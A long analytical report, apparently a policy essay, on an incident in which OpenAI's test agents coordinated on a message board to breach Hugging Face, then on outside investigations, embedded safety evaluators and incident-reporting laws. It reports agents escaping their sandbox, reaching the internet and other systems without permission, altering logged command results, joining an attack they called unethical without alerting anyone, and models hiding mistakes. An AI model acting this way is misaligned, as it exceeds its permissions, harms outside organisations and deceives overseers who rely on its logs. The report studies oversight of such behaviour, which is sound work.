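METR's explanation is more convincing, because agents that already have the answers gain little from stealing them. It probably doesn't apply to every agent, since some did download private benchmark files and the investigators found that agents joined in for various reasons. A company worried about stolen answers would guard its answers more closely, but that would have done little to stop agents that were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

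The investigators also added details about how the attack spread. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

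This makes the attack look more like a group effort that new agents joined with little hesitation than like many separate decisions to cheat. A summary of which systems the agents reached would not have shown that.

The disagreement over transcripts may be the more serious one. METR says that agents altered the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators were reading. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log. But OpenAI's plan to prevent another attack relies heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, so it matters whether agents can falsify what those monitors receive. Someone with access could settle the question by comparing the transcript of one of the 96 runs with the log the monitors would have used, but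 neither report describes such a comparison.

### What only OpenAI could tell

OpenAI's report describes warning signs that the company missed in the months before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the main message board appeared the next day. Axios put the missed signs in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

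Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and kept doing so after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI discovered the whole incident through an alert from this later activity.

No outsider could have worked this out from public traces, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But nobody outside the company checked it. The investigators could not ask why staff let the June run continue, because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation.

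The same is true of OpenAI's explanation of the causes. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from past training and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to access, and that some had received rewards for it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and thinks they carried the habit over to settings without one.

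This is a plausible account, and more specific than most companies have given of any failure. If it is right, other models trained in similar ways may behave the same way. But OpenAI chose which training runs the charts cover, the charts show only part of one run, and the investigators could not examine the training data. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents' training in collaboration might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this further.

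OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI designed or expanded this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A fairer test would use planted misbehaviour of kinds the designers haven't seen, and would also count false alarms.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven coordinators that the investigators had identified as the most important. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. The decline in activity afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the agents had given up or would have stopped by themselves. OpenAI's records of when each job started and ended would probably show why they stopped.

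### From one investigation to many

METR had published its proposal for such investigations just before it began work at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

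The investigators got the interviews and, by the end, nearly complete transcripts from OpenAI, but not the main model or the training data. Companies will find those much harder to share, because retraining a large model is expensive and training data is among their most closely guarded assets. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report is best read as an investigation of that kind, and a second stage should follow to cover the three subjects OpenAI's terms left out.

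The question about a wider pattern turned out to matter, because the edits to the German wiki and the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal both happened outside the week that the investigators studied closely.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents. One of the disclosures published with it described copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that hid their mistakes. No outsider could have found this case, so a regular channel for such reports is valuable. But when a company decides which events to report, readers also need to know how many it considered and left out, and why.

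Charnock and colleagues cite incidents at Anthropic as well as OpenAI in which agents evaded oversight or reached outside systems. Like the inquiry at OpenAI, METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents raises the questions of whether investigators can run the models involved and whether they can look beyond the events the company has already identified.

### Telling an isolated failure from a pattern

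If a company reports that agents escaped during one experiment, outsiders can't estimate the escape rate without knowing how many comparable experiments ended without an escape. If the company ran 50 experiments in total, the rate is probably around 2%, and could plausibly be anything from under 0.1% to about 11%. If it ran only two, the same incident would give a plausible range of about 1% to 99%.

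Even that number is uncertain, because a run can be counted as free of escapes only if someone checked it. If the company's monitoring detects half of all escapes, one known escape suggests about two in total.

Most of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined an effort that others had started, so the attack was not 700 independent failures. Counting it as a single failure, though, would hide how readily agents joined. A useful report from the company would give both the number of experiments and the number of agents in each.

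METR says only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The share that used the message board would be about 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.3% if there were 90,000. OpenAI has some reason to withhold the exact total, which could give competitors an idea of how much computing power it uses for testing. Publishing a range would protect most of that information and still let readers judge whether the behaviour was rare.

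The Hugging Face case suggests five things that an incident report should contain:

| Content | What it helps an outsider judge | What happened in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline, including alerts and decisions to continue | Whether staff missed or dismissed warnings | OpenAI published one, which no outsider checked |
| Transcripts, selected by a stated rule | Whether the company's summary matches what agents did | The investigators read about 1,300; the public got short excerpts and paraphrases |
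| Training conditions | Whether other models are likely to behave the same way | OpenAI published a summary, which no outsider checked |
| Near misses | Whether the failure had been building up | OpenAI listed several; outsiders later found other incidents |
| Runs in which nothing happened | How common the behaviour is | A rough minimum number of agents |

The public doesn't need all of this in full. Transcripts of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, so an outside investigator might read them and publish only the findings. The rule for selecting transcripts should still be public, because the first 285 in this investigation gave an incomplete picture.

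Near misses are easy to leave out because they did little damage, but they may be the best evidence of a pattern. The episodes in May and June make it harder to believe that the attack came from an unlucky combination of circumstances, which is roughly how OpenAI describes it. That explanation could seem reasonable to a reader who knew only about the events of 11 to 13 July.

OpenAI published one good comparison between the runs that went wrong and the rest. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Without the number of tasks in each group, readers couldn't tell how much the 93% meant. The comparison doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, partly because agents with hard tasks also tend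 to work for longer, and OpenAI found that longer runs made agents more likely to join the board. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the research model solvable tasks and the same amount of time.

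## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR and Redwood began their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack only after the attack was over. Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company, are meant to find weaknesses sooner. In their September paper on these assessments, Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have the same access as an employee who assesses similar risks.

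Some safety questions are hard to answer without working inside the company. An evaluator who prompts a model from outside can learn how it behaves, but not whether the company's monitors cover every place its agents work or whether anyone reads the alerts. Working on site also suits the company, which can keep its most sensitive records on its own machines.

### The pilots

The first pilot was METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, in which one researcher found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's pilot ran from 21 July, the day the company disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.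 The pilot overlapped with the six-day incident inquiry but was separate from it. The pilot's researchers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

The researchers examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes, so outsiders don't know how good the monitoring is now.

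OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private, because a detailed account of how to get past a monitor could help someone do it. But disclosing the number of any redactions, and whether they affected the conclusions, would not. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack marked the gaps in their report, so its readers know roughly how much is missing. Readers of the pilot's summary can't tell whether it is vague because METR and Redwood thought that was safest or because OpenAI removed the most important finding. METR and Redwood said they expected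 more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considers them key to verifying that AI companies follow their stated safety practices, and he promised an ongoing arrangement. He also said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

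The pledges therefore covered both what evaluators could see and what they could publish. The public needs both, because an evaluator who can't publish mainly helps the company, even with complete access, and one who has seen very little has little to publish.

OpenAI soon added detail, naming four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for the work (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Reuters reports that OpenAI also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing begins. This is a normal way to plan a project, but employees work differently. An employee who notices something odd in the logs can usually ask a colleague about it the same afternoon, while an evaluator whose contract doesn't cover those logs has to negotiate first.

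On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with four safety measures. In one, the companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord doesn't specify how these reviews should work, so a company could probably comply by letting a firm of its choice read some policies for a week and keeping the findings private. That is much less than Amodei and Altman had offered.

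### Negotiations over editorial control

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied only to individual people, METR could send different staff to each company. A ban on whole organisations could leave the public less informed, because METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could easily repeat its comparison of four companies in the Frontier Risk Report.

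Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

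Reuters relied on anonymous sources for the negotiations, but it also saw a contract that requires evaluators to get a company's consent before publishing confidential information. OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't match its own pilot. The pilot's summary came out later that month under terms that kept METR and Redwood from independently disclosing the redactions. OpenAI may have agreed to those terms in July and changed its practice afterwards, but the practice it described to Reuters did not yet apply to all the work evaluators were publishing about the company.

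A right to approve a report gives a company much more power than a right to redact it. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed 40% of planted attacks and describes the attacks. A company with a narrow right to redact can remove the description, but the public still learns the miss rate. If the company has to approve the report, it can hold it back until the evaluator rewrites the sentence as "the monitor has room for improvement". The company may never have to refuse outright, because an evaluator who wants to publish has a strong incentive to compromise.

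### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under the new policy was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. NPR reports that the Accenture team will have access similar to an employee's.

Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. NPR asked both companies about this potential conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports.

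Accenture's other business gives it a commercial interest in demand for Anthropic's products, which a damaging safety report could reduce. This doesn't show that Faculty will go easy on Anthropic, and the evaluators may have nothing to do with Accenture's sales staff. Accenture could ease the concern by disclosing how much the other business is worth and confirming that the people who run it have no say over Faculty's reports.

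Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. A newcomer could easily misread an unfamiliar system, so it makes sense for Anthropic to have a chance to comment. That reason doesn't justify requiring approval, however, because Anthropic could correct a mistake by commenting on the draft and, if the evaluator disagreed, publishing a reply.

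If Faculty starts on these terms, the public will have to rely on an evaluator that has a commercial tie to Anthropic and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its reports. METR is in a much stronger position because Anthropic's October scheme lets it publish without approval.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on OpenAI's description and two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR is examining reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

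| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? |
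| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chain of thought; selected tests; many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with Goodfire's own tools |
| Time | Six people for four months | No length given | Six weeks from early December | No length given |
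| Contact with staff | People OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | None listed | Researchers who can provide context | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Publication | Two reports; what employees say needs proof or attestation | Findings | One report, without results on internal-only models | Findings, as the work progresses |
| Redaction by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

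Apollo's project is large by the standards of the field. Six people working full-time for four months would do about 100 person-weeks of work, compared with six person-weeks in the summer pilot.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which a year earlier defined outside assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety.

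The claims need different evidence. To check the first, Apollo has to look for training runs in which a model did something subversive and got a high reward for it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the rewards and any available reasoning, and can query intermediate checkpoints, which is the right kind of evidence for this check.

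The claim about internal use is harder to check because it is about something that never happened. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempt, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 1,000 attempts in a million runs. Searching all the records for suspicious behaviour would work better, but Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods. If OpenAI had the main say over which period Apollo examined, finding no attempts would be little evidence about other periods.

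METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments, but only for one training run, the company's largest. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls the arrangement extremely narrow. Still, the largest run is a sensible place to start, and METR can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors didn't catch. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second, broader assessment of its monitoring, but it and METR haven't settled the scope.

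Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It can ask for more access during the examination, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse reasonable requests.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that a test for deception works well on a released model but misses half the deception in an internal one. It could publish only the reassuring result. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them. OpenAI presumably wants to avoid revealing unreleased products to competitors, and delaying publication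 until release would mostly achieve that. But results about a model that OpenAI never releases would then never be published. ITPro notes that OpenAI has held back its next Astra model over safety worries, and evidence about models like that may be the most useful.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience and says they will use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements. That could be valuable to OpenAI and eventually to its users. It is less useful as outside scrutiny, and Mother Jones finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

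### When a company declines to attest

Apollo needs either independent proof or OpenAI's attestation before it can publish what an employee tells it. If an employee said that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for two days during a training run, for example, Apollo could look for proof, such as a two-day gap in the monitor's records, or ask OpenAI to attest to it.

If OpenAI attests, the public learns about the two days from a source that can't easily deny it later. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo leaves the claim out of its report, but it can report the refusal and write, for example, that it could not establish whether monitoring was continuous. Readers would know that this question was unresolved, but not that an employee had already answered it.

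How much a reader can learn from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses to attest to true statements. A company should refuse to attest to anything false, but it might also refuse to attest to a true statement that is confidential, embarrassing or legally risky. Suppose the employees of each of two companies make 100 statements in total about safety problems, 60 of them true, and neither company attests to a false one.

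| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements it refuses to attest to | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| False statements it refuses to attest to | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| All refusals | 58 | 94 |
| Share of refused statements that are true | 31% | 57% |

A refusal by Company A is fairly good evidence that the employee was wrong, since it lowers the chance that the statement is true from 60% to 31%. A refusal by Company B is almost no evidence at all. Readers of a single report can't tell which kind of company refused. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received. OpenAI could help by giving one of a few standard reasons for each refusal, such as that the statement is false, that it is confidential, or that nobody could check it.

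The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees repeat rumours, misremember dates and often know only one part of a project. OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution. California sued the company over its safety practices on the day OpenAI announced these agreements, and an informal remark in a published report could be used in court.

But a request for attestation can expose the employee who spoke. OpenAI authorises Apollo's contacts, so it knows who they are. If only two of them worked on the monitor, a question about the monitor points to those two. Apollo could partly hide the source by asking about several topics at once, or by first looking for records that prove the point without the employee's account.

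### Approved contacts, Slack and three dismissals

Critics of the November agreements object most to how little the assessors can learn from staff. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to approved employees, and they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

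This could discourage the employees an evaluator would most like to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to ask the company for permission to say so. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. That helps an evaluator only if they already know about the warning and whom to ask for.

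According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where on-call staff let a suspicious run continue in June. An evaluator could see what staff knew at the time instead of relying on what they remember months later. Anthropic used Slack messages as evidence for its R&D Automation Index. OpenAI has understandable reasons to refuse unlimited access, since a company's messages also contain private conversations, legal advice and plans for unrelated products. Access to the channels about monitoring and incidents would be a reasonable compromise.

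The dispute intensified because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

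All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access and are not there to do one specific job. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Since Altman had already promised employee-like access, Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer.

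The criticism doesn't depend only on the word of the three dismissed employees, who may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs. Transluce, which agreed to OpenAI's terms, says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Outsiders don't know exactly what information the three shared, and OpenAI may have had a sound case for dismissing them. Even if it did, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

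OpenAI mainly answers that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Both points are fair. The agreements let outsiders examine unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning that few people outside AI companies have ever seen. But they fall short of what Altman promised, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI cites the accord in its announcement without mentioning Altman's pledge.

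Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators mainly for that purpose. A model could pass all of Apollo's tests even if its developer's staff routinely ignored alerts.

### Funding and independence

The evaluators depend on the companies to different degrees. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A company that lets outsiders read its training records needs a check like this, but it could also use the check to keep out a known critic. Publishing how many people it rejected, and the general reasons, would make that harder.

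METR takes no company money either, but acknowledges that its free use of models and its work with unreleased ones give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

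Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might approach it again.

Evaluators with no ties would be hard to find. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Disclosing ties and using a mix of evaluators with different ties is therefore more realistic than requiring complete separation.

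The companies' power over evaluators may do more harm than friendships do. The companies can offer access to whomever they like, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. SecureBio, for example, agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release, which was too little time for everything it wanted to do, and ended up with four. An evaluator who refuses such terms gets no access, and the company can still release the model.

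### Comparison with the terms evaluators want

In a public letter in September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Several organisations also use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Evaluators who use it publicly answer questions about an evaluation's working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

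Transluce's six weeks meet that figure, even though they included Christmas, and Transluce will document its conditions under AEF-1. The standard makes evaluations easier to compare, though it can't increase evaluators' access. For example, readers can quickly see from SecureBio's disclosure that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time.

Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend terms for nearly every part of an embedded assessment. OpenAI's agreements meet some of them and miss others by a wide margin:

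| | Recommended terms | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior alignment researchers | Agreed models, records and tests |
| Further requests | Granted unless the company gives a specific reason | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish the outcome of its requests |
| Duration | Continuous, with targeted inquiries after serious incidents | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
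| Public reports | Detailed, at least quarterly | Two from Apollo, one from Transluce |
| Redaction | A narrow right for the company; the evaluator says whether redactions matter | Broad categories; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Unresolved disagreements | To the board or another oversight body | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI does best on publication. Apollo and Transluce can both describe the limits of their work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency", which is already an improvement on the summer pilot. Several of OpenAI's security measures also match the advice of Charnock and colleagues, who accept that companies may need to supervise evaluators, vet them, limit what they take off site and make them wait before joining a competitor. Critics can therefore ask for employee-like access without asking OpenAI to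 give up these protections.

The largest gap is in duration. OpenAI changed its monitoring system during a three-week pilot, so a six-week assessment could be out of date before its report appears. An evaluator who stays can check whether a fix worked, which METR and Redwood haven't done for the weaknesses they found in July. If continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews in the meantime. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. That would be a step towards continuous assessment, though they haven't finalised the details.

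The agreements also leave out an important subject, security controls. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's four projects concentrate on alignment and, to a lesser extent, monitoring. None focuses mainly on security controls, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to escape from an isolated environment.

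The paper's terms would also bind the company after the evaluators report. A senior employee would be formally accountable for dealing with the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report regularly on its progress. After the summer pilot, outsiders had only OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards. A public list of recommendations could describe most of them in general terms, without revealing how any weakness worked.

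Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the recommended terms. But an evaluator with broad access will rely on more confidential information, so its report can end up with more important redactions, as METR's November report on the speedup in AI development did.

OpenAI's assessors will take longer to report. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, and Apollo's four months run until at least mid-March. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has already complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

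This is a brief report from a small outlet, and Meinke may have been describing only the first of the project's two stages. If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could test whether training gave one model an incentive to subvert its developers. But it could say little about whether OpenAI's models have tried to do so during internal use, because that evidence is in records of what the models did after training.

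## What companies must report to governments, and what the public gets

Apollo can complain that OpenAI has defined its assignment too narrowly, but it can't make the company broaden the work. Reporting laws apply without the company's consent. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to publish some safety information and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act also requires reporting. Much of what companies send to governments under these laws stays confidential, so the public may learn little from it.

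### Four laws compared

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The California and Illinois laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most duties in these two laws apply only to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

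The table's California column follows the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the binding AI Act with its voluntary code of practice.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
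|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Critical safety incidents | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Serious incidents and corrective measures; under the code, a safety report on each model |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Nearly the same as in California | Same as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
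| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risks, as in California | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
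| What becomes public | Safety framework; a report on each released model; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Similar company documents; a yearly report from the office | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Can researchers obtain incident reports? | No | Probably not | No | Unlikely, because of confidentiality rules |
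| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Only the Californian and European duties were in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The state deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happens and still meet them. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 19 July. If the attack had counted as an incident, the deadline would have been 3 August in California and about 22 July in Illinois. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either date. A reporting duty would be more useful for incidents that a company might otherwise never announce.

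### What California publishes and what it keeps confidential

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can satisfy this requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

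This duty doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI did not have to publish a report on that model. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only staff with a specific need can read them.

SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law does not require anyone outside the company to compare the explanation with the redacted text. METR made that comparison for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found an inaccurate label.

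California's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A complete form could therefore omit the transcripts, training conditions and near misses that would help the state judge whether the incident was part of a pattern.

Researchers can't obtain these forms because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense while a weakness is unfixed, and companies may also write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports. However, the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the company has fixed the problem.

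From 1 January 2027, the public will instead get a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. If the office received no qualifying reports in 2026, the first edition could record no incidents, even though AI agents broke into several organisations that year.

Large developers that fail to report face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest of them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

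### Applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face attack

Goyal and colleagues write that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 covers only narrowly defined incidents that occur outside an evaluation. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

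An event has to fit at least one of four categories in the law:

| Category | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No. The agents took private code, and nobody has reported any injuries |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because the damage was too small |
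| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported any injuries |
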